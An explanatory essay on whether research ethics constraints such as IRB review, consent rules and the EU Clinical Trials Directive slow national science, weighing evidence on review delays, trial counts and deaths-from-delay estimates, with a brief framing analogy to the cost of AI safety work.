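# Do research ethics rules slow national science, and what does the evidence say about the cost of AI safety?

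## The claim, and what would count as evidence for it

An *ethics constraint* is any rule that delays, sets conditions on, defunds or forbids research in order to protect people or respect a moral limit. Some constraints require a committee's permission before an experiment on people begins, or the informed consent of everyone who takes part. Others withhold public money from a line of research, or outlaw it. Scientists and politicians have long argued about how much such constraints disadvantage the countries that adopt them.

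The usual complaint is that oversight takes time and money, so research under strict rules slows down or moves elsewhere, and the country with the rules loses its scientific position. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) made this complaint officially in June 2026, when it announced a program to win back early clinical trials. Its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that "we have built a system that drives too much clinical research overseas." A committee of scientific advisers had already tied the growth of research regulation to worries about American competitiveness in the National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025). Other writers blame moral limits more than paperwork. According to Bioethics Today's *Rise in Chinese Research Raises Call for Updated Human Subjects Protections*, American scientists spend money getting around moral objections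 that other cultures do not share, and other countries have taken the lead as a result. Lawfare's *Let the Experts Shape U.S. Biotech Regulations* contains the same prediction about proposed safety rules for research on dangerous pathogens.

The AI version of the claim replaces countries with companies. A developer that holds a model back for testing, or uses staff and computing power to make it behave, incurs a *safety tax*, which is whatever it gives up in performance, time, money or sales for a safer system. A competitor that skips this work gets ahead, and if the competitor is foreign, the country may lose its lead too. The AI argument usually adds the premise that a small lead could settle the whole contest, which would make even a modest tax a *decisive cost*, one large enough to change who leads. Biomedicine is the obvious place to look for evidence because it has been under ethics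 constraints for half a century, long enough for researchers to measure some of the effects.

### Where the rules came from

In December 1946 an American military tribunal began trying 23 German physicians and administrators, some of whom had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Several doctors argued that their work differed little from pre-war German and American experiments, and that no law distinguished legal from illegal experiments on people. In response, the judges included ten conditions for such experiments in their August 1947 verdict, starting with the subject's voluntary consent. These conditions became known as the Nuremberg Code. Their legal force remained doubtful, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Nuremberg Code*, but later codes drew on them.

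The United States was conducting an unethical study of its own at the time. From 1932, the Public Health Service followed 600 Black men in Alabama, 399 of them with syphilis, to record the natural course of the disease. According to CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, researchers told the men they were treating them for "bad blood" and did not offer them penicillin even after it had become the treatment of choice, by 1943. The study ended in 1972, after an Associated Press story about it. A 1966 article by the physician Henry Beecher had already described numerous other unethical experiments at American institutions, and HHS counts that article among the origins of the current rules.

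In 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act, which created a commission that set out its principles five years later in *The Belmont Report*. Respect for persons is the basis for informed consent and for protecting people who cannot decide for themselves. Beneficence means avoiding harm, maximizing benefits and minimizing risks. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from it, an obvious concern after Tuskegee.

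Institutional review boards (IRBs), which many other countries call research ethics committees, apply the rules day to day. Under the Common Rule, a regulation that 15 federal agencies adopted in 1991, an IRB must approve most federally funded research on people before it starts. *Criteria for IRB approval of research* (2020), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the board to find the risks reasonable in relation to any benefits for the subjects and "the importance of the knowledge" that may result. The board therefore already weighs the value of the science, but not how American science stands against China's.

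Critics of the boards mostly accept the Belmont principles. IFP, a think tank that campaigns for faster science, traces the problem to the years from 1998 to 2002, when HHS suspended or restricted federally funded research at eight major hospitals and universities over failures in their IRB practices. Universities hired compliance staff, and on IFP's account documentation gradually displaced ethical judgment. If that is right, some of the burden of oversight protects no one, and a country could remove it without abandoning the principles. Measured delays would also reflect how the rule is administered, and may be much longer than the moral requirement behind it would cause.

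### Four kinds of rule

Ethics constraints act on research in different ways, and evidence about one tells little about another.

*Prior review* requires a scientist to get permission before starting a study. The main burden is project delay, the extra time that one study takes because of the rule. In *Research Regulatory Burden Redux* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), a member of the National Academies committee wrote that duplicative requirements of all types cause delays of weeks to months.

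*Conditions on how a study is run* apply for as long as the study lasts. Consent procedures, safety monitoring, insurance and reports on side effects all raise the cost of each trial. The James G. Martin Center, which wants looser regulation, describes regulation as an indirect tax and names the Common Rule as the most important one for science. The comparison with a tax is fair for this kind of rule, because a sponsor with a fixed budget runs fewer trials when each one costs more.

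A government can also leave work legal but *refuse to pay for it*. After scientists showed that they could make influenza and other dangerous viruses more dangerous, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) stopped funding such experiments for three years. When NIH lifted the moratorium, it set up panels to review this research in advance, according to Upworthy Science's *Regulation Too Often Shackles the Hands of Innovators*. How much a refusal slows research depends heavily on whether a charity, a company or a state government funds the work instead.

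*Prohibition* applies to privately funded work too. Where the law forbids a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, a scientist who wants the result must find another method or work in another country.

Prohibition is the most severe of the four, but it does not necessarily slow science the most. A ban may affect only a few laboratories, or an experiment that hardly anyone was ready to do, while a required review of a few weeks affects every study on human beings in the country.

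### Ethics review is not drug regulation

Much of the public complaint treats IRB review and Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation as one system. A psychologist with a federal grant for a memory experiment may need IRB approval but will never deal with the FDA. A company testing a new drug must deal with both. eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, the federal drug-trial regulation, bars the company from beginning a trial until an investigational new drug application (IND) is in effect. Cancer Consortium's *FDA Submission FAQ* adds that an FDA-regulated trial needs IRB approval whether or not it needs an IND.

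FDA reviewers look after the safety and rights of subjects in every phase of drug testing. This is their main concern in Phase 1, when a drug is first given to people, usually 20 to 80 of them, so the Phase 1 part of an investigational new drug application (IND) is an ethics constraint even if it isn't called ethics review. In later phases, reviewers also judge whether the trial is scientifically sound enough to show that the drug works. That requirement serves future buyers of the drug and has little to do with how research subjects are treated.

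The political debate mixes ethics rules with drug regulation. Outside the Beltway's *US Losing Edge in Medical Research* quotes at length from a New York Times essay by the genomics researcher Ruxandra Teslo, who objects both to several ethics boards reviewing one trial plan and to the FDA's manufacturing standards. Academic clinicians told her that these standards were the largest bottleneck for new cell and gene therapies. Think Global Health's *The United States Risks Losing Its Edge in Life Sciences Innovation* attributes the danger to a cautious FDA.

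HHS's *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), the plan behind the government's own program, is more useful because it breaks the time down by stage. An IND takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, a wait that HHS calls comparable to China's and Australia's. After that, IRB approval, contract negotiation and other requirements can together add up to 13 months, but contract negotiation is not ethics review. HHS also says much of the American delay comes before the application, when companies run manufacturing and toxicology studies, some of them unnecessary because the companies misunderstand what the FDA wants. Ethics review accounts for some of the total, but the plan gives no figure for its share.

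### Measuring a country's position

Researchers and officials measure "scientific position" in at least six ways, and each measure can change for reasons unrelated to ethics rules.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Volume of published research | Quality; work that companies keep to themselves; how to credit a paper with authors in several countries |
| Citations | Use of the work by other scientists | Anything recent, since citations take years to build up; the habit of citing colleagues at home |
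| Trial starts | Where testing on people begins | Size and quality of the trial; who owns the drug; whether the trial ever finishes |
| Patents | Inventions someone thought worth protecting | Trade secrets; patents that nobody uses; differences between patent offices |
| Approved products | Results that reach patients | Current conditions, since an approval reflects research from years before |
| World share | Position relative to everyone else | Whether the country's own output rose or fell |

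Most figures in the American debate are trial counts and shares. HHS reports that China's share of the world's Phase 1 trials passed the American share in 2021, and that in 2024 China registered over 7,100 clinical trials of all phases, 39 percent of the global total. Registration counts are attractive as evidence because they respond quickly to rule changes. But a trial of 20 people counts the same as a trial of 10,000, and the counts don't show whether the data will be useful. *Ethical Challenges of Developing New Drugs Overseas*, an article in the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, reports that senior FDA officials have warned they will look harder at whether foreign trial data are reliable, open to inspection and ethically obtained.

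Shares can also mislead because a country's share can fall while its research grows. According to the same newsletter, there were 10,417 drug-development programs worldwide in 2015 and 18,999 in 2024. A country that went from 5,000 of these programs to 6,000 over that period would have grown its research by a fifth, yet its share would have fallen from 48 to 32 percent. A headline about lost leadership would be accurate even if no rule had slowed the country's research.

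The National Academies cite survey estimates that American academics spend more than 40 percent of their research time on administrative and regulatory matters. This popular figure belongs to none of the six rows. It measures effort rather than output, and it covers financial reporting and security disclosures as well as ethics, so it cannot show how much IRBs slow the country's science.

### From a delayed project to a national loss

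Suppose a rule does hold up or shrink the projects it touches. The *national effect*, meaning the change that the rule causes in a country's research output or in its share of the world's, depends on two further things: how many projects the rule touches, and how much of the lost work gets done some other way. A simple formula for output joins them:

proportional loss = share of projects exposed × loss per exposed project × (1 − fraction made up by substitution)

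*Substitution* is research that continues after a restriction through other funders, places, partners or methods. In a hypothetical case, a rule affects 30 percent of a country's projects, each of those loses 20 percent of its output, and substitution recovers half of the loss. The country then loses 3 percent of its output (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03). A scientist in an affected laboratory sees the 20 percent loss and may honestly report a serious blow, even though the national loss is much smaller.

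The formula is rough because it treats projects as equally valuable and leaves out knock-on effects, such as a blocked experiment that would have supplied a tool to fifty other laboratories. It also gives a gross loss, before subtracting any harm or scandal that the rule prevented. An estimate of *national* loss should credit only substitution that stays in the country. If a company moves its trial from Boston to Melbourne, medicine loses little because the world still gets the result, but the American count loses a trial.

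The middle term causes the most mistakes, because people tend to include the wait itself, as if a six-month delay destroyed six months of research. If a laboratory finishes ten studies a year and a new rule adds six months before any study can start, work already under way continues, but nothing new begins for half a year. This later leaves a gap of about five studies in the results. Each new study's results arrive six months later than they would have, which may seriously harm patients who needed them in that time. But the gap doesn't grow, and the laboratory goes back to finishing ten studies a year indefinitely.

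Output falls permanently if researchers are idle while they wait for approval. If a study takes a team two years and the team has nothing else to do during the six-month wait, each study occupies two and a half years and the team completes a fifth fewer, which would account for the 20 percent in the invented example. A team that writes up old results or runs a second project in the meantime loses much less. Output also falls if projects are abandoned during the wait because a grant runs out or a doctoral student leaves. If one study in ten is abandoned, output falls by a tenth. Estimating the middle term therefore requires evidence on how much time teams spend idle and how many projects are abandoned, which a table of approval times does not contain.

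Review delays also add up when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. Ten one-year experiments in such a sequence take ten years, or twelve and a half if a three-month review precedes each one. If the scientists do other work during the reviews, a yearly count of papers would not show this delay.

### Why rivals matter, and how to compare them

A rule that reduces a country's scientific output weakens its position only if its rivals lose proportionally less. Suppose a country produces 30 of every 100 studies in the world and a rule reduces its output by 3 percent, or 0.9 of a study. If every other country also loses 3 percent, its share stays at 30 percent. If the others lose nothing, its share falls to 29.4 percent. If the missing work moves to the others, its share falls to 29.1 percent. The effect on a country's position therefore depends on how its rules differ from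 those of its competitors, which have rules too. China has a system of ethical review for research on people, though Bioethics Today describes much of its infrastructure as still under development.

That leaves the problem of telling a rule's effect from everything else that happened in the same years. The standard method is *difference-in-differences*, which sets the change in an affected group against the change over the same period in a similar unaffected one. Here is an invented case, with trial starts in a country that tightened its rules and in a neighbor that did not:

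| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Country with the new rule | 100 | 104 |
| Neighbor without it | 100 | 110 |

The first country gained four trials, while its neighbor gained ten. If the first country would otherwise have grown at the same pace, the rule left it with six fewer trials: (104 − 100) − (110 − 100) = −6. A minister who looked only at the first country's gain could announce that the rule had done no harm.

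This method assumes that the two countries would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Nobody can observe what the first country would have done without it. The best available check is whether the two moved together for several years beforehand, and a study that cannot show this deserves little confidence. The method can also overstate the loss if the rule pushes research abroad. Suppose that both countries would have reached 107 trials, but the rule moved three from the first country to its neighbor. The first country then ends at 104 and its neighbor at 110. The method reports a loss of six, twice the true figure, because it counts each trial that moved as both a loss to the first country and a gain to the second. A sound comparison group therefore has to be similar to the affected one and must not receive the research that the rule drives away.

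HHS's figures on China lack such a comparison. The department credits China's rise to faster approval, government backing and sustained investment, and a before-and-after count can't show how much each contributed. To separate their effects, a researcher would need a field of medicine in China that received the money but kept the old approval system, or one that got faster approval but no new money.

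## How long ethics review delays a study

HHS's plan for early trials doesn't give the ethics board's share of the delay, but some universities and hospitals publish their boards' review times. Review typically takes between one month and a little over four months when a study needs a meeting of the full board. Reviews of less risky studies are usually faster, but a few take more than a year.

### From submission to approval

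A researcher who wants to study people in the United States first writes a protocol, the detailed plan of the study, and submits it to an IRB with the consent form. The board's staff sort it by risk. A minimal-risk study that fits a category in the regulations, such as an anonymous survey, is *exempt*, and an administrator can clear it. Other minimal-risk work, such as taking a small blood sample, gets *expedited* review, usually from a single board member. Riskier studies go to a meeting of the full board. According to IFP, these include every clinical trial of a treatment.

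Boards often ask for changes before they approve a study. The researcher revises the protocol and sends it back, and some protocols go through two or more meetings. Published review times usually run from first submission to final approval, so they include days when the board was waiting for the researcher.

Published figures differ widely from board to board. *Reducing the Time for IRB Reviews* (2017) cites a national median time for full-board review, reported by the body that accredits research protection programs. Mount Sinai's *IRB Quarter 3 (Q3) Dashboard* (2025) and Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* give more recent figures. IFP's comparison uses older records from a Veterans Affairs (VA) medical center, which received 103 new protocols in the two years from June 2009. IFP calls the center's long waits representative, based on informal conversations with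 academics. WCG, a company that reviews protocols for a fee, advertises much shorter times in *How Long Does IRB Approval Take*.

| Board | Measure | Exempt (days) | Expedited (days) | Full board (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VA medical center, 2009–2011 | Median | 82 | 85 | 131 |
| US accreditation body, 2015 | Median | – | – | 39 |
| Mount Sinai, third quarter of 2025 | Median | – | 36 | 60 |
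| Boston University, third quarter of 2026 | Three quarters finished within | 17 | 11 | 41 |
| WCG | Company's own "typical" time | – | 1–3 | 5–8 |

Waits also vary widely within one institution. At the VA center, the fastest expedited review took 23 days and the slowest took 631. In IFP's worst case, a rare-disease study that used only stored samples waited two and a half years. The university made the investigators work through a staff "IRB writer," who took six months to produce a first draft. An independent board told IFP that it would almost certainly have declared the study exempt, in about seven days, for $1,105. IFP went looking for bad cases, so this one is weak evidence about the usual wait, but a researcher planning a grant has to consider the chance of a very long wait as well as the median. Still, 91 percent of survey respondents at Boston University called the time their own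 review took acceptable.

Researchers cause a good part of the delay. At the VA center, their slow replies to requested changes accounted for 80 percent of the extreme delays. *Quality Improvement Project Reveals Reasons for Long IRB Approval Process* (Relias Media) reports that a team examining slow protocols at Columbia University attributed most delays to researchers not describing their studies adequately. *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?* (Hunter, 2015) reports that applications in New South Wales spent an average of 77 days in review in 2012, including 32 days with the researchers. Boards may still be responsible for some of that time, since a researcher may be slow to answer because the board has asked for something trivial or confusing.

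Much of the delay that researchers experience as ethics review happens outside the review board. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* follows one low-risk study at 14 sites. The sites took an average of 45 days to submit the paperwork, their boards took 14 days to approve it, and the sites needed another 30 days to start. In *Recruitment activities for a nationwide, population-based, group-randomized trial*, a study across 48 VA facilities, median approval time fell from 255 days to 94 after the coordinating center added an experienced IRB specialist. The boards needed only two to four weeks. Separate research committees accounted for most of the remaining time, although many of them asked for essentially the same documents as the IRB.

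### Why nobody knows the size of the burden

Two teams reviewed the American evidence in 2011. Abbott and Grady gathered 43 studies, which showed that boards differ in how they apply the federal rules, how long they take and what they decide. The studies did not settle how well the boards protect anyone. Silberman and Kahn found 52 studies of costs. The two collections probably overlap a good deal.

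Silberman and Kahn counted part of ethics review as a burden only if it added nothing to the protection of participants. They readily found burdens of this kind. Boards that received identical protocols sometimes asked for different and even conflicting revisions, and some boards' decisions departed from federal guidance. But they could not estimate how large the burden was, because the existing studies were too limited and nobody collected national data. More data on waiting times would not be enough to apply their definition, because working out how much of a 60-day review is wasted also requires knowing how much the review protected participants.

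They considered the evidence too thin to base reform policy on, except for research at several centers, where review by several local boards was likely to be burdensome. IFP cites the same 52 studies to support its own reforms but leaves out the warning that the evidence is thin.

### One study, many boards

In a traditional multi-site study, each hospital's board reviews the same protocol. If one board insists on a change that affects the whole study, the others may have to review the protocol again. To avoid this, one board can review for everyone, while the other sites *cede* review to it under a written agreement. NIH has required this for American multi-site trials since January 2018. The Common Rule has required it since 2020 for multi-site research that HHS supports, according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by congressional auditors.

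IFP's main evidence that ceding review to a single board speeds approval comes from INVESTED, a trial of two influenza vaccines in patients with heart disease. *Transitioning to the National Institutes of Health single institutional review board model* reports that 13 sites that ceded review had approval after an average of 81 days, compared with 121 days without ceding. IFP describes this as a 33 percent gain, but the 121 days came from a single slow site, which is a weak comparison. The published average for academic medical centers, 103 days, is a better one, and it reduces the gain to about 21 percent. Ceding also cost more than the estimates for local review, at least at first, though the investigators expected a learning curve.

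Results elsewhere are mixed. *Factors Associated with IRB Review Time in a Non-Federally Funded Study* covers 85 sites that shared one board. Median times were longest at sites that used the SMART IRB agreement, the standard contract that NIH funded to make it easier for sites to hand review to another board. In a trial of blood pressure treatment in pregnancy, the median approval time was 41 days at seven sites with a shared board and 56 days at 38 sites with their own boards, a difference that could be due to chance. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* reports that a shared board took 11 months to approve the first hospital and then about one month for each later one. A single board may therefore be worthwhile for a study with thirty sites but not for one with three.

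Handing ethics review to an outside board leaves an institution's other reviews in place. Staff at a Michigan cancer trials unit reported to AACI, an association of cancer centers, that their local radiation, safety and similar committees still required separate submissions, so studies under an outside board took more staff effort overall. Harvard Catalyst's *Streamlining Human Research Protections* warns that the single-board process "might actually be harder" for institutions that expected to hand the work over. At Mount Sinai, studies under an outside board took a median of 70 days from submission to the final letter in the third quarter of 2025, ten days longer than studies reviewed by its own full board. These were different studies, so the gap is weak evidence, but it hardly suggests that outside review has solved the problem. Central review is not inherently faster either. *How do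 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* reports a median of 138 days for central approval and 50 for local approval, partly because many centers needed a local review after the central one.

The FDA proposed its own single-board requirement in September 2022, in *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research*. The rule would cover the American part of any multi-site study that the agency regulates, with some exceptions. It had not taken effect by February 2026, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cooperative research* (1981) still applied. Under that regulation, sites "may use joint review" but don't have to. Drug companies already send much of their research to outside boards voluntarily, so an FDA mandate might change less than the NIH one did.

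### Faster meetings and a choice of boards

The Medical College of Wisconsin's *Real-time IRB Experiment* describes an attempt to reduce the time protocols spend going back and forth between researchers and the board. The researcher attends the board's meeting, edits the protocol while the members continue with other business, and presents it again before they leave. The college reported a 40 percent cut in the time from submission to approval. Relias Media's *Real-Time IRB Process Reduces Turnaround by 71%* later reported a turnaround of 20 days, which implies that approval used to take about 69.

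The college tried this only with researchers who nominated themselves and who, within the previous two years, had had three or more protocols approved at the board's first meeting, with or without modifications. Their reviews would probably have been faster than average anyway. The current rules, in *Eligibility and Expectations for Real-Time IRB Review* (2026), still favor experienced teams and limit the scheme to departmental priorities. They also require researchers to finish all other committee reviews before a set deadline, so some of the waiting may happen before the measured period begins. The process surely saves time for the people who use it. A university that offered it to everyone should expect to cut review time by less than 71 percent, and would need board members willing to sit through longer meetings.

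IFP proposes letting federally funded researchers choose any qualified IRB. Their university could refuse only for practical or legal reasons, such as missing facilities. Federal rules already allow any compliant IRB to review a study if the researcher's institution agrees, but universities usually insist on their own. IFP would also stop universities from paying for their boards out of the general overhead on grants. Review would then have a visible price, and slow boards could lose customers. Fees need not be an obstacle, since IFP compared published prices at 44 universities with those of three independent boards and found that the two groups charged companies similar amounts for initial review.

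One objection is that a board that competes for researchers' business has a reason to be lenient. In 2009, GAO investigators sent a plan for a fictitious medical device to three independent boards, and one of them, which later closed, approved it. IFP answers that independent boards must follow the same regulations as other boards, and that a failed inspection would threaten their business. It adds that university boards also have conflicts of interest, because they review the work of colleagues who bring in grant money.

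The threat of inspection is weaker than IFP suggests. GAO counted about 2,300 American boards. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the HHS office that enforces the Common Rule, aimed for three or four routine inspections a year, and the FDA averaged 133 inspections of all types. At that rate, inspectors would need about 17 years to visit every board once. IFP rejects closer auditing of university boards because the government lacks the capacity, yet it relies on spot checks to keep independent boards honest. Its partial answer is that a few independent boards handle a large share of the work, so a few visits could cover a lot of research. GAO's figures support that. Independent boards' share of reviews of investigational drug research rose from 25 percent in 2012 to 48 percent in 2021, while mergers reduced the number of independent boards.

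Letting researchers choose their ethics board would probably help those stuck with a very slow one. The advertised review times exaggerate the benefit, because company trials arrive with professionally prepared paperwork and many university studies do not. No one knows whether participants would be less safe, or how well the current boards protect them.

### What happened when the government cut reviews

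A revised Common Rule, which took effect in January 2019, reduced review of low-risk research by adding two exempt categories and ending compulsory annual reviews for studies that had gone through expedited review. Tsan (2025), in *Impact of the Revised Common Rule on Enhancing Human Research Subject Protections*, examined what happened afterward at more than 100 VA research sites, where compliance officers audit consent forms every year.

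Between 2016 and 2024, the share of active studies that were exempt rose by 259 percent, and the share that needed continuing review fell by 44 percent. But three of Tsan's five measures of protection got worse. More consent forms were missing or unsigned, more privacy authorizations were missing, and more researchers kept working after a board's approval had lapsed. The other two measures, unexpected serious harms and research without any board approval, showed no significant trend. Tsan concluded that the revised rule was largely responsible for the decline.

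Tsan's own yearly figures make that conclusion doubtful:

| | 2016 | 2018 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt, share of active studies | 6.1% | 6.2% | 15.8% | 21.9% |
| Needed continuing review, share of audited studies | 83.2% | 85.2% | 62.3% | 46.9% |
| Required consent missing | 0.03% | 0.11% | 0.39% | 0.12% |
| Required privacy authorization missing | 0.56% | 0.66% | 1.43% | 0.85% |
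| Studies that continued during a lapse | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The exempt share was flat before the rule and rose every year after it, as one would expect if the rule caused the change. But nearly all of the increase in missing consent between 2016 and 2024 had happened by 2018, before the rule existed. The 300 percent rise depends on starting from 2016, the lowest of the nine years. Lapses are too rare to support any conclusion, and there were more in 2018 than in 2024.

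The peak in 2021 coincided with the COVID-19 pandemic. Tsan at first blamed the pandemic for the earlier deterioration, but changed his mind when the figures stayed above their 2016 level after 2022. His reasoning would be stronger with a comparison group, and one may have been available, because 23 percent of active VA studies still followed the old rule in 2024. He would have a much better case if consent failures had risen only among studies under the new rule, although studies under the old rule are also older and may differ in other ways. The paper shows convincingly that the revision cut the number of reviews, but it does not show that the revision harmed anyone.

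Tsan's study also doesn't show that the VA produced more science, because he counted reviews avoided, not days saved or papers published. He told the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck that researchers with exempt studies can go ahead without IRB review, which "saves researchers and IRBs a lot of time." But the number of active studies at VA sites fell by about 8 percent between 2016 and 2024. The pandemic and changes in funding could easily explain the drop, so it isn't evidence that lighter review failed to help. Still, the one large health system with good records had no visible surge in research after the largest recent reduction in American ethics review.

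### Deaths from delay

Some critics argue that ethics rules cause deaths by delaying research. Their standard example is ISIS-2, a trial of 17,187 suspected heart attack patients who received aspirin, the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase, both or neither. The two drugs together saved many lives. American doctors had to obtain detailed written consent, while British doctors could tell patients much less. Britain enrolled about 180 patients a month and the United States about 12. According to Undark (2024), a science magazine, the trial leader Rory Collins concluded that the American consent process had caused about 10,000 unnecessary deaths by delaying the result.

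Simon Whitney and Carl Schneider later turned this reasoning into a formula, which Hunter sets out:

lives lost = eligible patients per month × reduction in death rate × months of delay × increase in use of the treatment

For ISIS-2 they started with 19,633 eligible American patients a month. Treatment prevented 5.6 deaths per 100 patients, and doctors' use of it rose by about 75 percentage points after the results came out. They estimated that the trial would have finished eight months earlier if the United States had matched Britain's monthly enrollment. Multiplied together, these give 6,538 deaths. (The rounded inputs come to nearly 6,600.)

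Each input is uncertain, and the total changes in proportion to it. Collins assumed a six-month delay, which would reduce the total to about 4,900. If Americans had enrolled at Britain's rate per head, the trial would have finished 20 months sooner, and the total would exceed 16,000. City Journal's *Unblocking Medical Breakthroughs* gives a range of 3,600 to 10,000 for the estimates in circulation. All of these estimates assume that the consent rules caused the whole gap in enrollment. American cardiologists may have been less interested in a British-led trial, in which case faster consent would have helped less.

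Hunter raises three objections. One is that researchers would have a duty to obtain informed consent even if no regulation enforced it, so the time it takes shouldn't be blamed on regulation. This is partly persuasive, but researchers can respect a patient's choice without the 1,750-word form that American patients had to sign. The more serious problem for critics of IRBs is that the eight months came from a condition on how doctors ran the study, not from waiting for a board, so the most famous estimate of deaths from ethics review doesn't measure review times.

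Hunter also objects that ISIS-2 was exceptional because it tested a very effective treatment for a very common emergency. Many trials find that the treatment does not work, and delaying those results adds no deaths to this calculation. Whitney and Schneider acknowledged that an unusually effective treatment makes the toll look higher. A less careful review of Whitney's later book, on Astral Codex Ten, claims that the stricter system in place since the 1990s probably prevents fewer than ten deaths per decade and causes tens of thousands. No national data support either number.

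Hunter's last objection is that researchers work on other projects while they wait, so a delay to one study leaves the total amount of research, and therefore the number of lives saved, roughly the same. The claim about total research is plausible, but the claim about lives doesn't follow from it, because patients still receive each new treatment late. Christie and colleagues tried to estimate that loss in Australia. About 36,000 Australians died of cancer each year, and survival was improving by about 1 percent a year, or 360 lives. They calculated that a two-month delay would lose a sixth of that, or 60 lives a year. This figure is too high because it credits all of the improvement to research that Australian boards had delayed, when some of it came from other countries or had nothing to do with trials. A correct figure would still be above zero, and Hunter himself accepts that pointless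 delays may lead to some deaths.

A full account would also subtract the deaths that review prevents, but nobody has a good estimate of them. GAO found in 2023 that neither the FDA nor OHRP had assessed how well IRB reviews protect people, partly because no validated measures existed. Rosenfeld (2025), who reviewed Tsan's paper, wrote that there was still no commonly accepted direct measure.

### The missing national figure

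HHS agreed with GAO's recommendation that it look for ways to measure effectiveness, but two years later the National Academies still listed basic data collection among the options for reform. Their September 2025 report suggests that agencies gather evidence on whether the single-board policy works, and that a federal task force identify where reviews stall. It also proposes faster routes for emergencies and rare diseases, with deadlines for the boards. At least one effort to study parts of the revised Common Rule had already been disrupted in July 2025, when the government dismissed OHRP's director, Molly Klote, after six months in the job. *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) reports that she had arranged for the VA to fund a new staff member to do this work.

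No study appears to link the burden of a country's ethics boards to its scientific position, whether in papers, patents, trial starts or world share. At Mount Sinai, the median wait for full-board approval is 60 days. By a rough calculation, a team that waited that long before each two-year project, and did nothing else in the meantime, would complete about 8 percent fewer projects. If the team were idle for only a tenth of the wait, the loss would be less than 1 percent. This estimate ignores abandoned projects and the hours researchers spend on forms, and it overstates the loss for the many studies that never go to a full board.

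The United States doesn't look unusually slow next to the published times for boards abroad. Boards in New South Wales took 77 days on average. In the European comparison of 66 boards, the median wait to start one observational study of brain injury was 114 days, and waits at individual centers ranged from one day in Serbia and Romania to 535 days in the United Kingdom.

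## What happened when Europe and Japan tightened their trial laws

Slow ethics boards delay studies, and a trial law can also make each study more expensive for as long as the study runs. The European Union in 2004 and Japan in 2018 introduced laws that placed new duties on academic trials, which doctors and universities start without a company in charge. The number of academic trials then fell sharply in some countries and grew in others, and the difference seems to depend largely on who paid for the new duties.

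### Why academic trials suffer most

Under European law, every drug trial needs a sponsor, the person or organization legally responsible for it. The sponsor insures the participants, sends monitors to check hospital records and reports suspected side effects to the authorities. Much of this work costs about the same however many patients take part. The cancer researcher Markus Hartmann said in Science|Business' *Clinical trials slump after European directive, say researchers* (2005) that an EU-wide trial costs more or less the same with ten patients as with a hundred, because each country wants its own documents and reports.

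If a law adds €100,000 to the cost of every trial, a company spending €10 million on a trial of a new drug pays 1 percent more, while a university hospital spending €200,000 to compare two old drugs pays 50 percent more. The hospital also has no product whose sales could repay the money.

The European Organisation for Research and Treatment of Cancer (EORTC), which runs academic trials in many countries, published its own costs in the European Forum for Good Clinical Practice's *Impact on Clinical Research of European Legislation (ICREL)* (2009). Before the law changed, a single annual policy insured all its trials. Afterwards, it needed annual policies for six countries and a separate policy for each trial in 13 others. Its insurance costs rose by 63 percent between 2002 and 2005 and by another 128 percent the following year, to 3.7 times their 2002 level. Its staff for applications, monitoring,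 safety reports and quality checks grew from the equivalent of 69 full-time employees in 2003 to 76 in 2007, although it started fewer than half as many studies.

### The directive and its critics

The EU adopted its Clinical Trials Directive in April 2001 and required member states to apply it from May 1, 2004. Its aims included cutting red tape, harmonizing procedures and protecting patients (Hartmann and Hartmann-Vareilles, 2006, *The Clinical Trials Directive*). Before enrolling anyone, a sponsor needed approval from an ethics committee and authorization from the national drug regulator. Every drug trial also had to follow Good Clinical Practice, an international standard for running trials and keeping records. Drug companies already followed the standard, so this requirement was new mainly to academics.

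The Lancet published an article in 2003 about "the death of academic clinical trials." *The Unintended Consequences of Clinical Trials Regulations* reports that critics also expected companies to move trials to poorer countries. They warned that emergency medicine would suffer because doctors would have to find a legal representative to consent for an unconscious patient. Kent Woods, who headed the British drug regulator, was less worried. He expected the new procedure to discourage duplicate trials and trials of borderline quality. He pointed out that his agency had advised researchers to apply before the deadline, so a dip in the following months was no surprise.

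The 2001 directive took effect through national laws and left governments a lot of room to differ. The EORTC planned a survey of blood clots in chemotherapy patients. The survey added only two ultrasound scans to their normal care. Regulators in Denmark, Germany and the United Kingdom classed it as a clinical trial, while those in Belgium, France, Poland and the Netherlands did not. The EORTC closed the study early, after 64 patients had joined.

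### Europe's trial counts

The most alarming numbers came from Patrick Therasse, a director at the EORTC, who told Science|Business that the number of trials started each year had fallen from 27 to seven or eight within a decade, and that the new rules had raised research costs by 85 percent. The article presents the trial count as Europe's total, but it is evidently the EORTC's own, since thousands of trials start in Europe every year. The EORTC's later figures show 20, 21 and 18 new drug trials in 2002, 2003 and 2004, then 8, 9 and 9 in the next three years, which fits the timing of the directive well.

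The EORTC is an extreme case, however, because nearly all its trials ran in several countries. Differences between national laws added to its costs, which would not happen in a trial at one hospital. Its wait between finishing a protocol and enrolling the first patient grew by only 12 percent, from 311 days to 348, while the number of new trials halved. This suggests that cost mattered more than delay.

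The ICREL project, funded by the European Commission, surveyed regulators, ethics committees and sponsors across the EU to compare 2003 with 2007. Regulators reported that applications from companies rose by 11 percent and those from non-commercial sponsors fell by about 25 percent. The non-commercial decline was not statistically significant, because some countries had steep declines while others had increases.

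In the project's figures, companies reported that the whole approval process had become about 30 percent longer, even though regulators took less time to decide than before, 49 days on average in 2007, and ethics committees took about as long as they had in 2003. The groups were probably measuring different periods, since a regulator's figure leaves out the time a sponsor spends preparing different paperwork for each country.

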